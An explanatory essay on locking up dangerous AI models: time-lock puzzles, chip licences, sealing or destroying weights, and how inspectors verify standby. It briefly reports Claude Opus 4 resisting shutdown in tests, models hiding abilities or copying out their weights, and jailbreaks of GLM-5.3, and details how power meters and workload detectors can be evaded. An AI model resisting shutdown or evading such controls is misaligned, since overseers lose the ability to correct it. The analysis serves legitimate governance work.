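In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says nobody had found a way around the squarings, but each one required far fewer resources than expected. He adds that his 35-year estimate was within a factor of two, since the puzzle lasted 20 years. For a lock, it matters more that by 2019 anyone with the right chip could get through the supposed 35-year delay in two months.

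Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, say such schemes are really "step-lock" puzzles, because they fix the number of steps, not the time. Their alternative ties the puzzle to one physical chip. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond to inputs in its own way. The creator picks a random input, derives the key from the chip's response, and erases both. A solver then has to try inputs one after another on that same chip, so faster computers elsewhere don't help. Their prototype confirmed the predicted timing, but they say it is still an open problem whether an attacker could learn to imitate such a chip in software.

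#### When the clock starts

People can start solving a puzzle as soon as its creator publishes it, and the remaining delay shrinks only while someone is computing. If a company stores a five-day puzzle next to a sealed model, an employee can secretly solve it in January and use the key in June. The company then believes it has a five-day activation delay when it has none. If nobody starts early, the full delay remains, even years later. Puzzles therefore suit a fixed date better than a delay counted from a request, though Rivest and colleagues preferred trusted agents even for fixed dates when precise timing was essential.

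Making a new puzzle for each request would prevent early starts, but someone would have to hold the key in the meantime and could use it. A *verifiable delay function* avoids this problem because, unlike a puzzle, it needs no secret shortcut. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, defined it as a calculation that takes a set number of sequential steps but produces an answer that anyone can check quickly. Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, set one up so that nobody knows the shortcut, not even the person who runs the set-up.

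People can still start early if they know the input. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, prevent this by including a random number that nobody can predict before its release. They designed the method to check claims about how fast someone computed an answer, but a company could adapt it to count a delay from a request:

1. An employee asks to activate the model, and the keyholders publish a new random number.
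2. The employee runs the delay function on that number.
3. Each keyholder checks the answer and only then hands over a share of the key.

The keyholders don't need to agree on when the request arrived or trust anyone's clock, though three of them could still agree to skip the check.

On an Apple M4 computer, Yesmukhanov and Tlessova ran a million steps in 7 seconds and checked the answer in 12 milliseconds. At that speed, a five-day delay needs about 62 billion steps. But according to *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025), it is reasonable to assume that an attacker with special hardware could be ten times faster. That attacker would finish in 12 hours. To hold the attacker to five days, the company would need ten times as many steps, which would take its own M4 50 days. The company could narrow the gap by buying the fastest hardware itself.

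#### Keys that a network releases on schedule

Rivest and colleagues also described trusted agents who publish a new secret at regular times. People can encrypt a message so that only a future secret opens it, and can spread it over several agents so that no single one can open it early. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, applies a similar idea using the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that ran 23 computers in 2023. The members share a master key that none of them holds in full. Every 30 seconds, enough of them combine their shares to sign the number of the current time slot. That signature is also the decryption key for anything encrypted for that slot. drand (2023), the project behind the software, announced that the service went live in March 2023.

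Staff could, for example, lock a model's key until 1 March. Nobody would have to run a computer in the meantime, and faster chips wouldn't shorten the delay. The main risk is that enough members of the network collude to produce a key early, perhaps in secret. If the network shuts down, the key may never appear.

Once the date arrives, anyone with the encrypted file can open it, and even the person who encrypted it can't stop them. A dangerous model locked this way would become available on that date without any review of the evidence. The company can avoid this by encrypting the key a second time with a key of its own. The network then enforces the minimum wait, and the company's reviewers decide whether to open the second layer.

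### Hardware that needs permission

A company can encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can use them, which is one form of *model locking*. Each chip has a protected area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip uses a secret built in at the factory to prove what software it is running. A key server checks the proof and sends the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the enclave. The people who run the server set the delay, for example by making it wait five days before it sends the key, while the hardware only determines where the model can run.

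Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip with a secure enclave, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Ansari thinks such enclaves still need research before governments can rely on them, and cites a long series of successful attacks on SGX, Intel's earlier enclave.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a stricter version in which chips would encrypt the weights during training, and an outside body would have to release a key before anyone could move the model elsewhere. This would restrict public release and theft but not internal deployment, because the developer could still run the model on its own approved chips.

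Other researchers make a model work badly on the wrong hardware instead of encrypting it. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tie a model to features such as the number of clock cycles a chip needs for arithmetic. They aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient, but a thief willing to rework the model could still get it running. *LLA* (2025) changes some of a model's parameters according to a secret key and adds circuits to the chip to correct for the change. With a wrong key, the model performs much worse.

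Taalas, a chip company, goes furthest by building a model's weights permanently into silicon, so each chip can run only one model. Guards can count these chips, store them and see when one is missing, as they can with warheads. However, the weights used to make the chips are still ordinary files.

#### Licences and chips that start switched off

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an *offline licence* as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. The operator can carry the licence to the chip on a storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out a version that chipmakers could add within a year, ideally by updating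 the built-in software of chips they have already sold. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that skilled attackers may be able to tamper with this kind of software.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a more robust version in which chips are off by default. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit would control some operation that the chip needs:

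1. When the chip powers on, every circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
2. Each circuit generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for those numbers.
4. The circuits check the signature and increase their allowance, which falls with each operation the chip performs.

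An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip around them. Even 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. The authoriser's signing key is a weaker point, because whoever steals it can issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several independent parties.

This design suits an activation delay because the chip generates new random numbers for each licence. Nobody can prepare a licence in advance, and the authoriser can wait five days before signing. Cutting the power also becomes a more useful way to stand the model down, because the chips lose their allowance and need new licences before they can run again. If the authoriser only stops issuing licences, the model keeps running until its allowance runs out, which could take days.

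Licences apply to chips, though, not to models, so a company that already has licences for its everyday work could load a sealed model onto the same chips without asking anyone. Preventing this requires either separate chips for the sealed model or chips that can detect what they are running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the second option. In its design, usually called flexHEG, a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip and enforce rules on how it is used. Without a licence, the chip could still run small jobs and specific models that authorities had approved as safe, so a company could keep a weaker defensive system ready while the dangerous one stays sealed.

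#### What exists so far

In the United States, governments and chipmakers have focused on locating chips rather than disabling them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported on Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a data centre has and where they are. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips but would not let anyone disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it goes online.

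| Hardware lock | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enclaves on AI chips | Built and on sale, but not secure enough for governments to rely on, in Ansari's view |
| Chips with one model built in | Built by Taalas |
| Location tracking | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips; cannot switch them off |
| Models tied to particular hardware | Demonstrated in research |
| FlexHEG | Early prototype shown in November 2024, according to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* |
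| Chip-bound time-lock puzzles | Prototype that tests timing only |
| Encryption of weights from training onwards | Proposed; Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of one to five years of research |
| Offline licences for AI chips | Proposed, with a published firmware design |
| Chips that are off by default | Proposed, with a published circuit design |

A company that wants to lock up a model today can combine encryption, secret sharing and existing enclaves, but it can't yet buy AI chips that stay off until an outside authority approves their use.

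### Distance

Turner wanted to store nuclear warheads far from their missiles so that rearming would require a long, visible journey. An AI company could similarly keep a model's weights at one site and the chips that can run it at another, with no network connection between them. To activate the model, staff would have to get the storage drives released, carry them to the data centre and load them.

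Transporting the drives adds little delay. They would fit in a bag, and a car covers 300 kilometres in a few hours. If somebody connects the sites, nobody needs to make the trip, since a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer two terabytes in under half an hour. Most of the delay would come from the guards who release the drives, and they can shorten it. Distance does help in other ways, because an intruder on the company's network cannot reach the weights, and more people are likely to notice an unauthorised trip.

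Moving chips takes longer than moving files because a large cluster weighs many tonnes and needs power and cooling. But the company gains little by keeping its own chips far away if it can rent suitable ones elsewhere. Separation works best with an object that nobody can copy or replace, such as a Taalas chip or the chip that holds a physical time-lock puzzle.

A lock can also enforce a delay by sending signals over long distances, because they can't travel faster than light. Sayadi and colleagues describe an earlier system, CaSCaDE, that passes messages between satellites, so each step takes at least as long as the signal needs to travel. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit and return, for example, so a one-day delay would need roughly 350,000 of these round trips in a row. A faster chip can't shorten the travel time, but the company would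 depend on a complicated satellite network to open its vault.

### A copy outside the lock

Anyone with a decrypted copy of the weights and enough ordinary chips can bypass all these locks and run the model at once, without keyholders, a puzzle solution or a trip to the vault. The copy might be a backup that staff forgot, a version saved late in training, or a file someone took during an earlier activation.

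Copies of the encrypted files are much less dangerous than readable ones, as long as the key stays locked. A company that encrypts the weights only when it decides to seal the model must first find every earlier copy. Encrypting the weights from the start of training would avoid this, because no readable copy would ever leave the approved chips, but it requires hardware that doesn't exist yet.

Locks on chips are a partial exception, because someone with a stolen copy still needs chips to run it. If every suitable chip needed a licence, the thief would need one too. But Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in metering of computation, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Older chips without locks would remain in use during that time.

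Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, but for many models a thief would need a few dozen at most. According to the flexHEG proposal, determined criminals will nearly always find some unrestricted computing power, and limits on very small computations are largely futile. Chip locks could therefore do more to stop a rival from training a dangerous model, or from running millions of copies, than to stop a thief from starting a single copy.

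### Emergency overrides

A company that keeps a model for emergencies may not accept a lock that nobody can open quickly. The usual solution is an override that opens the lock faster in urgent cases. This lets the company start the model quickly, but an impostor or a panicking executive can also use the override.

A mathematical lock can have an override only if someone keeps another copy of the key, or the secret that gives a shortcut. Whoever holds it can activate the model at any time, so the delay depends on them, not the mathematics. Hardware licences need an emergency arrangement anyway, because a network failure could otherwise stop chips in legitimate use. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, backup routes such as satellite links or couriers, and spare copies of the signing key in several places. Each spare copy makes it less likely that the chips become permanently useless,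 but more likely that someone steals the key.

The simple model of activation delays can be used to work out when an override is worthwhile. In its first example, false activations cause a loss of 100 units a year with no delay, and the best delay cuts the total loss to 28. Suppose the company adds an override that handles every real emergency immediately. It can then make the ordinary delay as long as it likes, and the only remaining losses come from false activations that get through the override. If a share *s* of all false activations gets through, the loss is 100·*s* units a year, which is less than 28 only if the override stops more than 72% of them.

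Requiring more keyholders in exchange for a shorter wait can make an override more selective. The ordinary route might need three of five keyholders and a five-day wait, and the override four of five with no wait. If each holder is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least four are reachable about 98% of the time. If an impostor has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each holder, the chance of deceiving at least three is about 1 in 120, compared with about 1 in 2,200 for at least four.

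The assumption that the holders decide independently is doubtful in an emergency. All five may see the same alarming report, speak to the same executive and feel the same pressure to act. If the report is wrong, a fourth holder adds little protection. It would help more to choose a holder who works elsewhere and has a separate source of information, and to treat silence as a refusal.

The company can also limit what an override unlocks. An emergency licence could cover a small number of chips for a few hours, after which the model would stop unless someone renewed it. This limits how long a mistake lasts, but a few hours may be enough for serious harm. Staff could reduce this risk by keeping the model off the internet. However, the model may need a connection to respond to a fast attack on computer networks, which is one of the most likely reasons to use the override.

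## Sealing a model's weights or destroying them

A company that considers a model too dangerous to run could seal its weights or destroy them. If it seals them, it can still unseal or destroy them later. Once it has destroyed every copy, it can't get that model back, though it could train a similar one.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists studied choices like this before they arose in AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a valley. If people may later learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit, because they can still build the dam after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that a planner who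 replaces uncertain future benefits with their average will choose the irreversible course too often.

The following example applies this to a dangerous model, using invented numbers. A company has a model it dare not run today. In five years, researchers will know whether they can control it. There is a 30% chance that they can, in which case running it is worth 100 units, and a 70% chance that they can't, in which case running it would cost 200. Without the new knowledge, running the model has an average value of

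0.3·100 − 0.7·200 = −110

so the company would never run it, and a sealed copy would be useless. With the knowledge, the company runs the model only in the good case, and the sealed copy is worth 0.3·100 = 30. That 30 is the quasi-option value. If guarding the copy costs 2 units, sealing beats destruction by 28, even though the model will probably turn out to be uncontrollable.

But sealed weights are also weights that someone can steal, and nobody can undo a theft. If the yearly chance of theft is *p*, and a theft does 500 units of harm on average, the value of sealing falls to

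28 − 500·(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)

| Yearly chance of theft | Chance of theft within five years | Value of sealing, compared with destruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 25.5 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 9.6% | −20 |
| 5% | 22.6% | −85 |

Destroying the weights becomes the better choice when the chance of theft exceeds about 1.1% a year. This break-even point is roughly the value of the sealed copy divided by the harm from a theft times the number of years, or 28/(500·5). If a theft did ten times as much harm, the break-even point would be about 0.11%.

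Security experts would struggle to tell a vault with a yearly risk of one in a hundred from one with a risk of one in a thousand, so a calculation like this can't settle a real case. But it does show that the length of the wait matters, since at a yearly risk of 2%, sealing is worthwhile if the answer comes within two years but not if it takes five. So a company with a specific study in mind has a better case for sealing than one that keeps a model because it might be useful some day.

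### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise appears to cover Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily.

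Anthropic gave as its reasons four drawbacks of retiring old models, including that some users are attached to particular models and that researchers can still learn from old models by comparing them with new ones. Retirement might also harm the models themselves if they have morally relevant experiences or preferences, though Anthropic called this the most speculative of the four.

The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when testers left it no other option, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes a model will have less cause to resist retirement if its weights survive. The company also interviews models before they retire and records any preferences they express about future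 models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic describes preservation as a cheap first step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors". This option-value argument is strong for an ordinary retired model, because storage costs little and a thief would gain little from a model that newer ones have overtaken. Neither point holds for a model that its owner considers too dangerous to run.

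The original promise had no exception for such a model. In a later document about Claude's character and values, Anthropic added that it would keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. Some researchers have proposed a treaty that would require companies to destroy certain existing models, which could create such a duty. Anthropic didn't say whether extreme danger would be enough by itself. It also said it would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist, in which case someone else would have to guard them.

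#### The case against the promise

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case for promising to keep its models' weights, but objects that the promise could oblige it to keep those of a dangerous model. People have often discovered new abilities in AI models months after release, and a capable model may hide its abilities during testing. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model already in use is extremely good at designing biological weapons. An outsider might steal the weights, or the model or a related one might copy them out of the company. Haggstrom argues that keeping the weights would be unacceptably reckless if the danger is severe enough, and that Anthropic should not have made the promise because such a discovery is plausible.

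Haggstrom also rejects the safety reason, arguing that if people adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should not have built and deployed that AI in the first place. This is a fair criticism of the decision to build and deploy such a model, but it is little help to a company that already has one and must choose the safest way to retire it.

One of Haggstrom's readers replied that the company could move the weights to a high-security site with no network connection, let researchers study the model there for a time, and set a date for permanent deletion. Haggstrom accepts that isolated storage may make sense in some circumstances, but worries that an earlier promise would distort the decision.

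Sealing a model's weights protects well against escape, because the model isn't running, and it makes theft harder. Sealing protects less well during studies, when researchers have to take the model off standby.

Haggstrom's scenario also combines stopping the model with deleting it, which a company can decide separately. In an emergency, staff need to stop the model at once. They could then encrypt the weights, divide the key and decide about deletion a week later, when they know more. If no readable copy remains, they could still destroy the model then by destroying the key. Waiting adds some risk of theft but avoids an irreversible decision on the first day.

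### The last smallpox virus

Governments have faced a similar choice over smallpox for more than four decades. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two years earlier, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, had died of smallpox caught from a laboratory in the same building, which showed the danger of keeping samples. Laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and by the mid-1980s only two declared collections remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. Russia moved the other from Moscow to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994.

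The organisation's experts recommended destroying both collections by the end of 1993. Its member states later set destruction for June 1999, then postponed it until the end of 2002 at the latest. In 2002 they agreed to keep the virus for further research without fixing a new date for its destruction, and they put off the decision again in 2011 and 2014. Supporters of destruction feared an accident or a theft. Opponents wanted live virus for testing drugs and vaccines, and suspected that some country might have kept a secret stock. American scientists used live virus in developing tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that the United States approved in 2018.

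Each postponement was defensible because there was always another drug to test. Option value can justify waiting indefinitely if nobody decides beforehand which findings would end the wait. A sealed AI model's deletion date would face the same pressure to be postponed, particularly if the people who want to study the model can also move the date.

In 2014, workers clearing out a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. These vials would have survived even if governments had destroyed both official collections in 1993. A company that deletes a model can likewise leave forgotten backups behind.

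New technology then weakened the case for destruction. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, as a record to keep after the samples were gone. In 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA made by a commercial supplier. By then, an advisory group to the World Health Organization had concluded that DNA synthesis made it impossible to rule out a return of smallpox, whatever happened to the two collections. Destroying them would still prevent a leak or theft from those sites, but it would no longer ensure that the virus was gone for good.

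There has been no known theft from either site that stores smallpox virus. That is encouraging for sealed storage, but for decades nobody could rebuild the virus, whereas others may match a sealed AI model within months.

### How soon others catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the time it takes such models to catch up with closed ones is a rough upper limit on how long an ability stays scarce. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared open and closed models on computer-security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models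 on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by finding when a public closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

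These gaps probably understate how long a sealed model would stay ahead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a sealed model would also be private. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can also distil a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, but a sealed model produces none. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that tighter chip controls and defences against distillation could widen the Chinese models' lag to nine months.

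Even so, the delay will likely be about a year at most, unless the sealed model is far ahead of everything its owner has released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model was skilled at attacking software, and expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. After the release of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, the head of technology at the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack.

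*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that by late September GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's measurements also show a gap of only about half a year.

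In the five months between the two announcements, defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If Anthropic had sealed or destroyed the model in April, the defenders would have lost that help, and GLM-5.3 would probably have appeared anyway.

#### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains that this keeps happening because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once one model has reached it. The cost of training the very best model, meanwhile, rises every year. Toner argues that a government can therefore limit who can build the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep a fixed ability from spreading, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and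 more people as the ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years, even without better chips. Running a model of fixed ability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best AI from a year or less earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

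The earlier example changes if the model is cheap to rebuild. If others release an equally able model after one year, a theft does extra harm only during that year. The sealed copy loses most of its value, because the company could use the other model instead. If the copy is now worth 10 units in the good case, the value of sealing is 0.3·10 − 2 − 500·*p*. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, the wrong choice now loses 9 units, compared with 20 before. Destruction becomes the better choice when the yearly chance of theft is above just 0.2%, because the company gives up little by deleting a model it could soon replace.

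### Whom withholding delays

The average delay hides large differences between groups. Commey's model of withheld AI, the source of the formula for defenders' head starts, treats these groups separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, have routes to a substitute that ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, often lack. If adversaries obtain substitutes at an average rate of *λ*_S a year and defenders at *λ*_D, restriction gives the adversaries an advantage in access exactly when *λ*_S is greater than *λ*_D.

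In Commey's baseline, *λ*_S is 0.95 and *λ*_D is 0.70, so defenders wait about 17 months on average, some four months longer than adversaries. These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. A group with rate *λ* has a chance of e^(−*λt*) of still having no substitute after *t* years, which is also the amount of access that an immediate release would have added. After one year, this gives:

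| Group | Has a substitute despite the restriction | Lacks one because of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Almost all |

The last group would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find one. Restriction delays these people most, and much of its benefit comes from that delay. Against a state that already has an equivalent model, restriction achieves nothing and deprives defenders of a tool.

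A head start for selected defenders can also do little good. If the defenders need an average of two years to put protection in place and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it would hardly help. As adversaries get faster, the best length for a head start shrinks towards zero.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access rose to 32%, almost level with open weights with safeguards.

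Commey doesn't recommend one policy for every model. Before deciding on a release, reviewers should estimate how long each group would need to find a substitute and how much the release would add to each group's abilities. They should also count the people who would gain access only through a public release. To assess a head start for chosen defenders, they need to know how quickly those defenders can act and how much of the exposed software they cover. For safeguards, reviewers should separately measure how much misuse they deter and how much legitimate work they obstruct.

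Sealing is stricter than any of the four policies, because not even selected defenders can use the model. It prevents leaks through customers and employees, but it delays every defender. Sealing is therefore hardest to justify when adversaries will soon have a substitute and defenders could make good use of the model in the meantime.

Toner calls the period before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it for defensive measures that often need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or helping power companies improve their security. Toner supports keeping new models private for a while, which lengthens the buffer, but warns that the buffer could still be too short if progress is very fast.

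### Dangerous abilities and dangerous goals

Toner limits this argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that act against human control. This distinction also affects whether to seal or destroy a model. Someone else's model will probably soon match a model's dangerous capabilities, but the danger from a model's own harmful goals is much more specific to its weights. Destroying those weights permanently removes that model, even if rivals release equally capable ones with different goals.

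However, a company that deletes such a model loses the best evidence of how it went wrong. The same training methods might produce the same goals in its successor, and researchers could no longer compare the two. This is a good reason to seal the weights for a limited time, let a small team study them on isolated computers, and choose the deletion date before the work begins. Someone outside the team should decide on any extension, because the smallpox deadline was postponed so often. When the study ends, the company should destroy the weights unless it has learned how to control the model. Under its current promise, Anthropic could destroy them only if it considered the danger an extreme case.

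## Verifying that an AI system is on standby

A company that seals a model for its own reasons has nobody to convince. If two rival states agree to keep dangerous AI systems on standby, each will want proof that the other has done so. Their inspectors would have to confirm three things:

- The declared weights are sealed.
- Nobody is running another copy.
- The owner can't secretly shorten the activation delay.

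Inspectors could probably confirm that a model's weights are sealed. They could watch staff encrypt the weights, lock the drives in a vault and attach numbered seals. They could also record a hash of the encrypted file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Recomputing the hash later would show whether anyone had altered or swapped the file, without revealing anything useful about the weights. Confirming what the file contains is harder, because an encrypted model looks like random data. A state could seal a weaker model and keep the dangerous one. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test the model just before staff encrypt it, on a computer that both states trust.

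Inspectors cannot tell from examining the vault whether someone is running another copy of the AI system, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. To rule out a copy, they would have to search every storage device in the country.

Whether the owner can shorten the delay depends on the lock. If five employees of one company hold shares of the key, a foreign inspector can't tell when three of them combine their shares. A rival state can be more confident if its own inspectors hold a share that every activation requires, but it can then block a justified activation. It still has to trust that nobody kept a spare key.

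### Why most proposals watch chips

Because weights are hard to track, most proposals call for monitoring the chips that run them. Chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a handful of factories, and unlike weights, they can't be copied. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on these facts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group.

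This approach, like locks on chips, works much better against secret training than against a single secret copy of a sealed model, because running one copy may take only a few dozen chips.

#### Counting chips

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the total with a register. Scher and Thiergart say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that these visits could begin immediately if states allowed access. Ansari also considers such visits usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

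A count covers only the chips that a state declares. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and the ones it identified house 15% of the chips. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Scher and Abecassis's team estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

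Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of 32 H100s uses about 22 kilowatts, less than 1/400 as much, and would fit in an ordinary building.

#### Measuring power

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply limits how much work a chip can do unnoticed. The limit is loose, because the energy per calculation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. An operator can do the declared work with less energy than expected and use the difference for hidden work.

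Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work could be hidden from a power meter on Nvidia A100 chips. If inspectors have only the meter and know the declared number format, they can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. With several further checks and assumptions about the hidden work, the upper limit falls to 0.059, but one of the checks requires reading the chip's clock speed from outside, which nobody can yet do reliably enough.

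The researchers say an idle machine offers "almost no cover". Their figures suggest that it still offers some. When a chip has no declared work, the largest share of its capacity that an operator could hide is

Δ*P* / (*r*·*F*)

Here Δ*P* is the uncertainty in idle power (41.2 watts), *r* is the energy per hidden operation, and *F* is the chip's capacity (312 trillion operations per second). For realistic AI work, with *r* at 2.53 trillionths of a joule, the result is about 5% of the chip's capacity. In a data centre with 10,000 idle chips, this would equal the full output of 500 chips, more than enough to run a sealed model. The estimate is rough, since it scales up from single chips and assumes the operator can choose any idle state, including the one just after heavy work, when power use is high. But it shows why inspectors should insist that chips are switched off, because any power reading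 above zero is then a violation.

A finer method tracks moment-to-moment changes in the electric current. Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, nearly all of which was idle time.

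This is promising for an idle data centre, where any work would look unfamiliar. It is less useful for finding a sealed model in a busy data centre, because the permitted work there is also inference, and Kimpson didn't test whether the detector could tell two models apart. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. At the rate Kimpson measured, 10,000 sensors would produce more than 1,000 an hour, though inspectors could look for alarms that occur on several chips at the same time.

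The detector can also fail without anyone noticing. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, the detector completely missed the hardest case when the samples used to set its alarm threshold included 90 seconds of training. Inspectors therefore have to control the recording and regularly test the detector with work it should catch. Kimpson compares this to warhead inspections that match each weapon against a reference item, where the hard part is proving that the reference item is genuine.

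#### Other signs

| Sign | What it can detect | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Weights leaving a site, or outsiders using a model there | Drives that someone carries out | Ordinary monitoring exists; equipment that both states trust is still being designed |
| Seals and cameras | An opened vault; chips that staff add, remove or alter | Copies made before the sealing | Routine in nuclear inspections |
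| Workload records | Jobs that differ from their descriptions | Jobs that nobody recorded | Companies keep records now; methods for checking them privately need work |
| Attestation by hardware, in which a chip reports what it is running | Prohibited software on a working, secure chip | Chips without the feature, or with broken security | Research |

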